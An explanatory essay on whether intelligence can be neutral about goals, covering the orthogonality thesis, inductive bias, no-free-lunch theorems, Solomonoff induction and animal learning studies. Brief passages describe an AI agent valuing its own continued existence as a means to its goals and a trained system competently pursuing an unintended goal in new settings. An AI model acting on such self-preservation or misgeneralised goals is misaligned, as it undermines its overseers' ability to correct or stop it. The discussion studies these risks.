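# Can general intelligence be neutral about goals, or do capable learners need built-in values?

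## What would it mean for an intelligence to be neutral about goals?

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve many kinds of problems, including unfamiliar ones. People have long disagreed about how it relates to goals. One view is that learning, predicting and planning involve no preference about how the world should turn out, so a mind of any ability could pursue almost anything. The opposing view is that a learner becomes capable only because some things matter to it from the start. The question arises in psychology and biology because newborn animals have tendencies they did not learn from experience. In philosophy, it is a question about belief and desire. David Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. In artificial intelligence research, the debate centres on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim in *The Superintelligent Will*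 (2012) that intelligence and final goals can vary independently.

Both sides can agree that every learner needs biases of some sort, but they disagree about whether those biases have to include preferences. Biases include both assumptions about what is true (food tends to lie near water) and leanings about what is good (sugar is worth having), and the dispute depends on distinguishing the two.

### The basic terms

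A hypothetical robot that runs on fruit has found some in five places, each with water nearby and a red rock overhead. "Fruit lies near water" and "fruit lies under red rocks" fit the five finds equally well, so the finds alone give the robot no reason to try one kind of place before the other. Whatever leads it to favour one rule is its inductive bias. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and Desjardins quote and then broaden. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, notes that a billion past sunrises do not logically guarantee another, so anyone who expects one is relying on an inductive bias.

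A prior is an inductive bias expressed as probabilities assigned before seeing the data. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.9 for the water rule and 0.1 for the rock rule, or odds of nine to one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies those odds by the ratio of how well the two rules predicted what happened. Both rules predicted the five finds equally well, so the ratio is one and the odds are still nine to one. A single find under a red rock in a dry place would change them.

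So far nothing makes finding food better than missing it. For that the robot needs something like a reward, the signal that a learner's training or learning process increases. If a reward follows every mouthful of sugar, the process strengthens whatever the robot did just before. A utility function does a different job. It ranks outcomes by number, and an agent that has one acts to make the number as high as possible on average. In the notation of decision theory, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

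EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

For each outcome *o*, the agent multiplies the outcome's probability P, given the action, by its utility U, and adds up the results. P represents the agent's beliefs and U its values. Real minds may or may not separate the two this neatly. The reward used in training also doesn't automatically become the trained system's utility function. A robot rewarded with sugar that was always under red rocks may learn to seek red rocks instead of sugar.

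An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls final goals "terminal" and adds that philosophers disagree about which goals count as terminal. Survival can be either kind of goal. Many people value staying alive for its own sake. An artificial agent that doesn't would still often have a reason to stay around, as Bostrom points out, because its continued existence makes it more likely to achieve its other goals.

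With these terms, we can state the orthogonality thesis in a weak and a strong form. Weak orthogonality is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible. The "almost" allows for exceptions such as Bostrom's example of an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not remain intelligent for long. Strong orthogonality is the claim that pairing intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once, which no agent could do because the goal itself is contradictory.

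### Three meanings of "goal-neutral"

People who call an intelligence goal-neutral may mean that it has no final goal, that it would serve any goal equally well, or that what it has learned contains no preferences. A system can meet one of these conditions but not another.

The Scientist AI, a design from the research organisation LawZero, is an attempt to build a highly intelligent system with no final goal. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match the frequencies in its data has no such preference, but it acquires one if someone artificially doubles the weight on one class. To keep preferences out of their own system, they propose training it without any information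 about whether its predictions led to good or bad results. However, a forecast can change the thing it forecasts, so a system that learns to be accurate could come to favour forecasts that make themselves true. To avoid this, they would train it to estimate how probable an event would be if the system gave one answer or another, though they acknowledge that checking such estimates accurately is an open problem. The design describes precisely what having no goal would involve, but the system is still being built and doesn't yet show that a capable mind can work without one.

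A system can be neutral about goals in the sense that it could serve any goal it is given equally well. A commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism* suggests a program that searches through possible sequences of actions but leaves the user to specify how outcomes are scored. The program has no goal until the user does this. An agent that already has a goal can also be neutral in this sense, if its knowledge and planning would work just as well for a different one. Perfect equality is unlikely in practice. For example, a robot that has mapped every river and smell in a valley is better prepared to find fruit than to count clouds.

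The orthogonality thesis does not require any particular system to be neutral in this way. Yudkowsky is explicit that it concerns the whole range of possible designs, and claims that for a given goal, at least one suitable agent could exist. Some designs suit some goals badly. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical model of an ideal learner with limits on its computing time and size, can only have goals about its sensory input, such as a reward signal. Adapting it to pursue a goal in the outside world, such as making large diamonds, would not be easy. The thesis could be true even if every actual mind were stuck with its own goals.

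On two accounts, a pretrained language model has no final goal, but what it has learned is far from neutral. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text that people wrote for their own purposes. Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers the unfinished sentence "Killing innocent people is". A model that predicts human writing well is very unlikely to continue with "OK", because the people who produced the writing disapprove of killing, and the model has learned their values along with their knowledge. Heylighen nonetheless denies that the model has goals of its own. In his view, it has acquired preferences with no drive behind them, and it takes its goals from the user. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of the Scientist AI, also classes a pretrained language model as not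 goal-directed, because it does not act to push its environment towards a preferred state.

"Contains a preference" can mean representing a preference or having one. A historian can know exactly what Napoleon wanted without wanting any of it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Ghosn et al., 2026) bases a formal safety argument on this difference: a predictor can forecast agents and the consequences of their actions without choosing its outputs to bring anything about. The difference shrinks once the predictions are used to act. A system that predicts an ambitious general's next order and then issues it behaves like an ambitious general. A reply under *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism* acknowledges that the character users assemble from a neutral predictor will almost certainly not be neutral, even if the machinery that runs it is. A claim that a language model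 is neutral therefore needs to specify whether it is about the predictor or the character.

### Expectations, learning biases and values

The foraging robot could have several kinds of built-in bias. One is a built-in expectation, an unlearned assumption about how the world is. The robot might assume, for example, that food lies near water. This can be mistaken, and if the robot starts work in a region where fruit grows only on dry hills, experience should correct it.

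Or the robot might notice smells more readily than colours, so that it connects food with a smell after two finds but with a colour only after twenty. This is a learning bias, an unlearned tendency to notice some things, or connect some pairs of events, more readily than others. It affects which patterns the robot learns first and which it may never learn, but it contains no information about where the food is.

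Contact with sugar might also trigger a reward in the robot's learning system. The robot then has a built-in value, an unlearned tendency to treat some outcomes as better than others, so that they reward or punish. No discovery about hills or rivers could show this tendency to be false. Sugar is a value for the robot because of the reward, not because of the energy it supplies. Heylighen observes that data centres need electricity, much as organisms need food, but that the supply plays no part in the AI's decisions, and the AI would just stop if the power failed. Similarly, if sugar charged a robot's battery but its controller registered nothing, sugar would play no part in the robot's decisions.

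This three-way division is a working one for this question, not an established classification. Versace and Vallortigara (2015) draw a similar line in *Origins of Knowledge*, their review of what young animals can do without relevant experience. They separate predispositions to attend to, approach or avoid particular stimuli from unlearned assumptions about physical facts. Fruit flies, for example, have an unlearned attraction to laying their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a citrus compound that helps protect against parasitic wasps. An example of an unlearned assumption is that newly hatched chicks that have never seen one object hide another expect a vanished object to be behind a screen large enough to conceal it.

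Versace and Vallortigara group learning biases with assumptions, and attending with approaching. For the question of goals, it is better to separate each pair, because a learner could have many learning biases without preferring any outcome to another, and an animal may turn towards something without finding it rewarding.

Animals can combine different kinds of starting bias. Wang, Vasas and colleagues (2025) exposed newborn chicks to an artificial companion of a single colour and then tested their responses to other colours. Without any reinforcement, the chicks preferred some colours they had never seen, and they learned some colours faster than others. A starting bias is a value-laden prior if it includes at least one built-in value, whatever else it includes.

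### When does a bias act as a goal?

A robot that heads for the river may expect food there, may just have noticed the river first, or may find water rewarding in itself. We can't tell which by watching it walk, but changing its circumstances can help us find out.

One way to tell whether the robot has a goal is to see what it does when something blocks its usual route to the river. William James described what to look for in a passage from *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* reproduces. Iron filings move straight towards a magnet, and Romeo moves just as straight towards Juliet. If a card is in the way, the filings press against it, but if a wall is in the way, Romeo climbs it, changing his path to reach the same end. If the robot meets a fence and finds a gate, digs, or waits for someone to open it, then reaching the river looks like a goal. If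 it keeps driving into the fence, it has only a habit. The difference is a matter of degree. A bacterium that changes direction whenever the concentration of food falls, an example Heylighen uses, will get around some obstacles, but only by that one method.

The robot could also end up somewhere quite unlike the place that formed the bias. A mere habit tends to fail in an unfamiliar setting. In what AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation, a trained system pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) stresses that such a system stays competent and does not behave at random. Suppose the designers trained the robot to find sugar in a forest where sugar always lay under red rocks, then moved it to a desert where the two never occur together. If it crosses the desert efficiently from one red rock to the next, it has a goal, though not the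 one its designers intended.

The outcome may also be only a means to something else, which we can test by removing whatever it was a means to. For example, we could connect the robot to mains power, teach it that the river no longer leads to food, and see whether it still goes there. If it stops, the river was an instrumental goal, pursued because of what the robot expected it to lead to. If it continues, and still finds new routes when something gets in its way, the river has become a final goal. The new routes matter because an old habit can also persist for a while. The final goal need not have been built in. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive the need they once served.

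A bias acts as a goal to the extent that the system pursues an outcome by new means when the usual one fails, in unfamiliar settings, and even when the outcome serves nothing else the system wants. A learning bias alone does not meet these criteria because it involves no outcome to pursue. A built-in value may not meet them either. For example, sugar could reward a robot and strengthen its habits one at a time without the robot ever acting in order to get sugar.

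Published tests of goal-directedness measure something slightly different. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the Functional Intentionality Test, which Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) derived from American case law and philosophical writing on intent. It grades an AI system on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. Systems that abandon a task immediately score lowest on commitment, and those that keep to long-term plans through mild disturbances score higher. The purpose score depends partly on whether the system keeps its goal despite ambiguity and hostile attempts to redirect it. These criteria overlap with the question about obstacles and, in part, with the one about new settings. But an assistant could score well on all five by persistently carrying out a task its user gave it, so finding out whether a system has a final goal of its own requires taking the assigned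 task away.

### The neutral engine and the learner that cares

Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which an agent can use to pursue any goal. Yudkowsky supports this view with a thought experiment. If aliens credibly offered a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. How many paperclips a plan would yield is a factual question, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same answers. Such an agent would do science without needing to love it, because science leads to more paperclips.

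In Heylighen's account, an organism is a capable learner because it already values some things. Values here are systematic preferences, and they operate well before any deliberate choice. An animal, for example, spits out a bitter berry without first learning that it is poisonous. Knowledge and values evolved together, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and its perception picks out dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the rest. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) takes a related position and lists emotion and valuation, and the ability to form goals from within, among the requirements for general intelligence.

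Some versions of these answers are compatible. A robot might need a built-in taste for sugar or novelty to learn much, yet later be able to take on almost any final goal. Bostrom could accept that. Heylighen makes a stronger claim, that an intelligence that actually separated what it knows from what it values would be overwhelmed by possibilities, however it was built. If he is right, a neutral intelligence could work only in very simple worlds. Even if he is wrong, the values that help a learner become capable might also limit what it can later come to want.

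## Can anything learn without built-in biases?

A learner with no built-in biases could store its observations but would have no basis for predicting anything else. David Hume set out the problem in 1748. People expect the patterns they have seen to continue, and if asked why, they can reply that such expectations have usually come true. But in replying this way they assume that the past is a guide to the future, which is what they were trying to justify. Hume attributed these inferences to custom, a tendency of human nature that comes before any argument for it, and did not think people could or should give them up.

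Mitchell made a similar case about machines in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, the 1980 paper that contains his definition of bias. Suppose a program learning a category keeps every rule that fits its examples, with no limit on what counts as a rule, and classifies each new case by a vote among those rules. For every rule that includes the new case, another rule gives the same answers on all the examples but excludes the new case, so the vote is always a tie. More examples don't help, because they settle only the cases they contain. Mitchell concluded that researchers should stop treating bias as a defect to remove, and should state a program's biases as openly as its data.

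### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert describes the theorems he first published in the 1990s as a formal version of worries that go back to Hume. The theorems show, roughly, that all learning algorithms do equally well on cases outside their data if we average over every pattern the world might contain. We can work through a small version in full by adapting an example about bowls of oatmeal from Sterkenburg and Grünwald's *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2021).

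Suppose the fruit-eating robot describes each place by three yes/no features: water nearby, a red rock overhead and a sweet smell. That gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of place, and we assume each kind either always has fruit or never does. The robot has checked five kinds. It found fruit in the three with water and none in the two without. It has not checked places with water alone, with a rock alone, or with a rock and a smell but no water.

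If the robot follows the rule "fruit lies near water", it will expect fruit in the places with water alone and nowhere else among the unchecked kinds. A contrary robot has made the same five observations but makes the opposite guess about each unchecked kind. There are eight ways the truth could turn out:

| Water alone | Rock and smell | Rock alone | Water rule: correct guesses | Contrary rule: correct guesses |
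|---|---|---|---|---|
| fruit | fruit | fruit | 1 | 2 |
| fruit | fruit | none | 2 | 1 |
| fruit | none | fruit | 2 | 1 |
| fruit | none | none | 3 | 0 |
| none | fruit | fruit | 0 | 3 |
| none | fruit | none | 1 | 2 |
| none | none | fruit | 1 | 2 |
| none | none | none | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | | | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other set of guesses would have the same average. Whatever the robot guesses about one kind of place, it is right in four of the eight possibilities, so on average 1.5 of its three guesses are right.

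The average changes if some possibilities are more likely than others. Wolpert's general formula has the form

expected performance = Σ P(*f*) × performance on *f*

where *f* runs over the possible patterns and P(*f*) is the probability that the world contains that pattern. The table gives each pattern a probability of one eighth. If we instead give the pattern that matches the water rule a probability of one half and divide the rest equally among the other seven, the water rule gets about 2.1 guesses right on average and the contrary rule about 0.9. Wolpert describes this as alignment between the learner and the world. A learner succeeds to the extent that its biases fit the patterns it actually meets.

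The theorem applies even to methods that scientists take for granted. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the data, tests several algorithms on it and keeps the one that does best. Averaged over all possible patterns, this does no better on new cases than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the algorithm that does worst. Wolpert argues that preferring cross-validation involves an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. He does not recommend anti-cross-validation, and he concedes that it is hard to construct a case in which it does better.

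Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weighting. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the chance of fruit in a new kind of place is one half, no matter how many other kinds the robot has checked. The weighting therefore assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything, so all learners do equally well there. They think Wolpert needs to justify using it and has not done so. They defend a weaker claim instead, that for any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the fifth row of the table, for example, the water rule gets nothing right and the contrary rule gets everything right. The weaker claim doesn't depend on how common such situations are, and it is enough to show that every learner that works from data alone has a bias.

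They add that many standard algorithms need a model from the user as well as data. The model is a set of candidate rules, and the algorithm finds the best one in the set. This makes the algorithm itself fairly generic, but the user still introduces a bias by supplying the model.

### A prior for every computable pattern

If a learner must have a bias, we might hope for one that suits every problem with a pattern to find. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that takes in every pattern a computer could produce. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives it as

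M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

Here *x* is a string of ones and zeros, the sum covers every program *p* whose output begins with *x*, and ℓ(*p*) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight. Suppose the robot writes 1 for every place with fruit and 0 for every place without, and its record so far is 1111. If "print 1 for ever" takes 10 bits and "print 1 four times, then 0 for ever" takes 18, the shorter program starts with 2⁸ = 256 times the weight. Both programs fit the record, so the shorter one keeps that advantage and the robot strongly expects another 1. To get the exact probability of another 1, it divides M(11111) by M(1111).

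Sterkenburg (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction* that a weighted mixture of predictors never does much worse than any one of its members. Surprise can be measured in bits, with one bit for an outcome the learner gave a probability of one half. The mixture's total surprise then exceeds a member's by at most −log₂ of that member's starting weight. With this prior, a pattern that an 18-bit program produces exactly therefore gives the learner about 18 bits of surprise in total, however long the sequence runs.

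But no computer can run the method exactly, and in 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument that nothing computable could replace it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence of 1s and 0s by always choosing the next digit to be the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. A program can generate this sequence, because the predictor is itself a program, but the predictor never gives the correct digit a probability above one half. So every learner that we could build fails on some computable pattern. Unlike the table, this argument doesn't depend on averaging.

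Solomonoff's prior also requires a choice of computer, called the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the computer that runs it. On one machine "fruit lies near water" might be a short program and "fruit lies under red rocks" a long one, while another machine might have a one-symbol instruction for red rocks. By the invariance theorem, the shortest descriptions on any two general-purpose machines differ in length by at most a constant, because each machine can imitate the other using a translating program. But the constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the machines. The effect of a 200-bit translator is negligible over a trillion observations, but after only five it could shift the odds between two rules by a factor of up to 2²⁰⁰.

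Defenders of the method reply that learners with different machines tend to agree as they see more data, and that we can approximate the prior even if we can't compute it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that neither reply yields a universal prior, because computable approximations need not agree in the long run.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used the same weighting to define intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they describe it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward. The agent's score is

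Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ), the environment's complexity, is the length of the shortest program that describes it. An environment of complexity 5 has a weight of 1/32, and one of complexity 15 has a weight of 1/32,768. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that these weights make the score depend almost entirely on performance in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, even though almost all environments are more complex than that.

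Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the four numbers equally well and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the emphasis on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The example shows that people share a preference for simple rules, but it doesn't show that simple rules are more often true.

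The choice of reference machine matters more for an agent than for a predictor. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), changing the machine adds only a constant number of wrong predictions about a computable sequence, but it can drastically change how an agent behaves. A predictor sees the same data whatever it believes, whereas an agent with an unlucky prior may never take the actions that would correct that prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) conclude that the intelligence measure, which Hutter helped propose, is "entirely subjective".

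In this definition, the agent always seeks reward, but the environment determines what brings reward, so the same agent might have to collect fruit in one environment and avoid it in another. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective could be intelligent in an abstract sense, but they leave that possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would have no practical consequences. They needed a goal to measure intelligence, but did not show that learning depends on one.

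### How far one bias can stretch

The no-free-lunch theorem averages over worlds very unlike ours. Nearly all possible data are noise, with no description much shorter than the data. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the share of bit strings that a program could shorten by *k* bits or more is at most 2^(1−*k*), so fewer than one string in 500,000 can be shortened by even 20 bits. The datasets people work with, from photographs to tables of airline delays, compress far more than that. A single bias towards simplicity might therefore work in many fields, even though it would fail in most imaginable worlds.

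To see whether neural networks have such a bias, the researchers trained image-recognition networks on data that had nothing to do with images. They turned rows from tables about advertising clicks, flight delays and other subjects into pictures, with one pixel for each column. The networks were designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are related. That wasn't true of these pictures, but the networks still learned to classify new rows well. The researchers could explain most of this success by how much the trained networks could be compressed.

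The team also tested language models. They generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, much as it does under Solomonoff's prior, and the largest version favoured simple sequences more than the smaller ones did. Training strengthened a preference that already existed. Before learning from any human writing, versions of the smaller model GPT-2 with random settings also produced repetitive ten-digit strings far more often than chance would.

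Wolpert would accept these results but deny that they refute him. He says that a simplicity prior is one more assumption about the world, and that observing that the world is not uniformly random doesn't tell us which learner to use. He is right that the experiments don't justify induction. But they are relevant to whether each field needs its own specialised learner, and on that question the evidence favours Goldblum and colleagues, because the same few designs have worked across images, text and tables. Their tests also depended on how they defined simplicity, which they measured by short arithmetic formulas in one case and by repetition in the other.

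Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) show how much that choice matters in *Cognitive Thermometers*. There are 65,536 ways to sort the combinations of four yes/no features into two groups. A language with nine logical operators can express each of them in at most eight symbols, but if the only operators are "or" and "not", some need up to thirty-five. Instead of counting symbols, they propose measuring how quickly a neural network learns a meaning. In one experiment, networks learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". No language seems to have a single word like "some" or "most" with that last kind of meaning. A larger study found much the same order of difficulty in LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence step by step, and in transformers, the design behind current language models.

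One conjecture is that all sufficiently general learners find roughly the same meanings easy to learn, provided those meanings are natural. Without that restriction, the no-free-lunch theorem shows that the conjecture is false. The evidence so far comes mostly from two families of neural network, which are a narrow sample of possible learners. Human adults learning invented words showed the same pattern in one study, but they already spoke languages that follow it.

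### LeCun and Hassabis on "general"

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, called the concept "complete BS" on a podcast. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (2025), citing Fast Company, reports his argument that people seem general to themselves only because they cannot imagine the problems they are unable to think about. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

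LeCun used "general" to mean good at problems of every kind. People don't meet that standard. They play chess badly compared with computers, for example, partly because they can't hold enough positions in memory. Hassabis meant that a system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and large AI models both come close. He also granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, so the two did not disagree about the no-free-lunch theorem itself.

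LeCun and three colleagues developed his side in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They deny that people are general in either sense, since a person with finite memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that researchers should aim for systems that quickly learn to outdo people at any human task and can also learn useful tasks beyond human reach. They infer from the no-free-lunch theorem that specialized systems will outperform general ones.

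The theorem doesn't justify that inference, because it averages over all possible problems, and the useful ones may have a great deal in common. Their argument about limited resources is stronger, because a system that divides a fixed budget among more unrelated tasks has less for each. Hassabis's position also needs a qualification. A computer with unlimited memory can run any program, but that doesn't mean it can find the right one from the data. No single computable learner can find every computable pattern, as Putnam argued.

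The proposal also depends on what counts as useful. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict their target to tasks with "utility" to exclude an endless supply of pointless ones, but they don't define the word. Somebody has to decide which tasks are worth learning, though in their proposal that could be the people who build the system rather than the system itself.

### A preference among hypotheses

LeCun said on the same podcast that being intelligent does not make something want to dominate. This is consistent with his view that intelligence is always specialised, because the no-free-lunch theorem requires a learner to be specialised in what it treats as likely rather than what it wants.

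The robot has to favour the water rule over the contrary rule before it can predict anything about the three unchecked kinds of place, but its goal doesn't have to be getting fruit. A second robot, built to keep its wheels out of rotting fruit, could start with the same odds, make the same five observations and reach the same predictions, then drive away from the water. The theorem constrains P, the agent's beliefs, in the formula for expected utility, but not U, its values.

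Counting correct guesses as successes doesn't build in a preference, because the table would be the same if neither robot cared about being right. But uneven scoring does change the result. Suppose a robot loses three points for missing fruit and one for a wasted trip. Averaged over the eight possibilities, a robot that always guesses "fruit" loses 1.5 points and one that never does loses 4.5, so the two are no longer equal. These penalties favor guessing "fruit" but give the robot no information about where fruit grows. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorem need not hold when the measure of error changes, and Wolpert acknowledges such exceptions.

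Mitchell included the intended use of a generalisation among the legitimate sources of bias, and gave as an example a case where some errors are worse than others. A value can therefore influence which rule a learner adopts. But the theorem shows only that something must influence the choice, and a preference for short programs or smooth curves would be enough. An argument for built-in values therefore needs a further premise, such as that a learner with limited time cannot decide what to look at unless some outcomes already matter to it.

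## Do animals learn by one general process or by many specialised ones?

Every learner needs biases, but the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open whether one set of biases can work for many kinds of problem. Psychologists and biologists argued about this in animals for much of the twentieth century. One side held that animals have domain-general learning, a single process they use for everything from finding food to avoiding danger. The other held that they have many adaptive specialisations, mechanisms that natural selection shaped for one kind of problem each.

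The view that animals learn by one general process dominated American psychology in the mid-twentieth century. Clark Hull wrote in 1945 that all mammals, including people, behave according to "the same set of primary laws". B. F. Skinner expected rats and people to differ only in complexity and in language. *The comparative psychology of intelligence* (Macphail, 1987) cites both men to show how common the assumption was. If the laws of learning are universal, it hardly matters which animal or task a researcher studies, and many researchers settled on rats pressing levers and pigeons pecking keys. *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (Timberlake, 2001) describes how experimenters chose artificial tasks to keep instinct out of the results. On the general-process view, an animal should be able to learn to connect any signal it can detect with any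 consequence, and all such pairings should be about equally easy to learn.

### Taste with illness, light with shock

John Garcia came across a counterexample in the 1950s while studying low doses of radiation. Irradiated rats drank less than usual in the radiation chamber but not in their home cages. The chamber had plastic bottles and the cages had glass ones, so Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a slight taste and that the rats had connected this taste with feeling ill.

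In 1966, Garcia and Robert Koelling published the experiment that made the effect famous. As Domjan (2015) describes it in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, rats licked a spout that gave them saccharin-flavoured water, and their licks also set off a light and a noise. Afterwards, some rats were made ill by radiation or a lithium injection, and others received a shock to the feet. After several rounds, the researchers tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste far more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

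The reversal rules out some simple explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice, both groups would have learned more about the taste. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have avoided both cues more than the shocked rats did. Domjan adds that the experiment revealed as much about fear as about poison, though people usually remember it for the poison, since the shocked rats learned little about the taste.

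But the experiment had no control groups. Every rat experienced the cues and a punishment together, so nobody could tell how much the rats would have drunk without training, or whether the punishment had to follow the cue to make them avoid it. Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested in 1976 that illness might make a rat wary of tastes in general, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat learning that one thing led to another. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that this does happen. Rats that had just had a shock avoided unfamiliar lights and noises but not an unfamiliar taste, and rats that had received lithium 35 minutes earlier did the reverse. But this wariness was absent five minutes after a shock and six hours after lithium.

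Miller and Domjan tested whether rats also learn the specific connection by giving every trained rat both punishments, a day apart, with only one following the cue. Each rat had one training trial. After three days of sessions in the apparatus without cues or punishments, each rat could choose between drinking plain water and drinking from the spout that produced its cue.

| Cue on day 1 | What followed the cue | Day 2 | Result on day 6 |
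|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Lithium | Shock | No sign of learning |
| Light | Shock | Lithium | Almost complete avoidance |
| Light | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |
| Saccharin | Lithium | Shock | Almost complete avoidance |
| Saccharin | Shock | Lithium | No sign of learning |
| Saccharin | Harmless injection | Harmless injection | Comparison group |

All the trained rats had been through illness and shock, so general wariness could not explain why only some of them avoided their cue. Miller later found the same pattern in behaviour other than drinking. Rats froze at a noise that had come before a shock, and they gaped and wiped their chins at a taste that had come before illness.

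The rats were adults, though, and might have learned from a lifetime of meals that tastes lead to sensations in the gut, so Domjan and colleagues tested pups, first at five days old and then at one day old. The pups' eyes and ears were still closed, so the researchers replaced the light with a smooth cardboard surface. Illness made the pups avoid only the taste, and shock made them avoid only the cardboard. Experience in the womb could conceivably explain this, but Domjan thinks a strong genetic basis is more plausible. The one-day-old pups learned to avoid the taste only if the lithium came immediately, whereas adult rats can connect a taste with an illness that begins hours later. The ability to learn over long delays therefore seems to be separate from the tendency to connect taste with illness.

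Domjan estimates that fewer than a dozen papers have used the full design, with both kinds of cue and both kinds of punishment, and his own group published five of them. That is few for such a well-known effect, but the later experiments address the main objections to the first one. They show a learning bias, like the foraging robot's readiness to learn about smells. The bias makes a rat suspect its last meal when it falls ill, but doesn't specify which foods are poisonous. It is useful only if illness is already bad for the rat, which is a separate matter of built-in value.

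### What evolution prepares an animal to learn

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, found a different problem when they trained animals for amusement parks. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961) describes a raccoon they had taught to drop a coin into a container for food. Given two coins, it held on to them, rubbed them together and dipped them in and out of the container, much as raccoons handle prey. Pigs that had learned to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" began dropping them on the way and pushing them along the ground with their snouts. These habits delayed the food, so reward should have eliminated them, but they got worse over time. The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Their observations lacked the controlled comparisons of the later rat studies, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that reward can maintain any act an animal can perform.

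In 1970 the psychologist Martin Seligman grouped such cases under the name preparedness. He proposed a scale based on how much experience an animal needs to learn a connection. Prepared connections, such as taste with illness, are at one end and may take one trial. Unprepared ones, such as pressing a lever for food, are in the middle and take more practice. Animals learn connections at the far end only with great difficulty or not at all. The scale describes these differences but doesn't explain them. If the only evidence that rats are prepared to connect taste with illness is that they learn it quickly, preparedness can't also be the reason they learn it quickly.

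The usual explanation was that in the wild, bad food makes animals ill and bright lights don't. The biologist Aimee Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that such explanations had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", because people devised them after seeing the results. She and David Stephens tested the idea by letting learning evolve in fruit flies. For 40 generations, they controlled how reliably a colour or an odour went with quinine, a bitter chemical that flies avoid. They then checked whether natural selection went the way they had predicted, without selecting the best learners for breeding themselves.

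Reliability is the central quantity in the model, and an example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a fly has tasted quinine in a place with a certain colour and odour, and must now choose between two places, one of which is bitter. The remembered odour marks the bitter place 90% of the time, while the remembered colour marks it 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A fly that learns only about the odour avoids quinine 90% of the time. Another fly learns equally well about both cues and picks at random when they conflict. Both cues are right 45% of the time and they conflict 50% of the time, so this fly avoids quinine 0.45 + (0.5 × 0.5) = 70% of the time. A fly that learns nothing avoids it 50% of the time.

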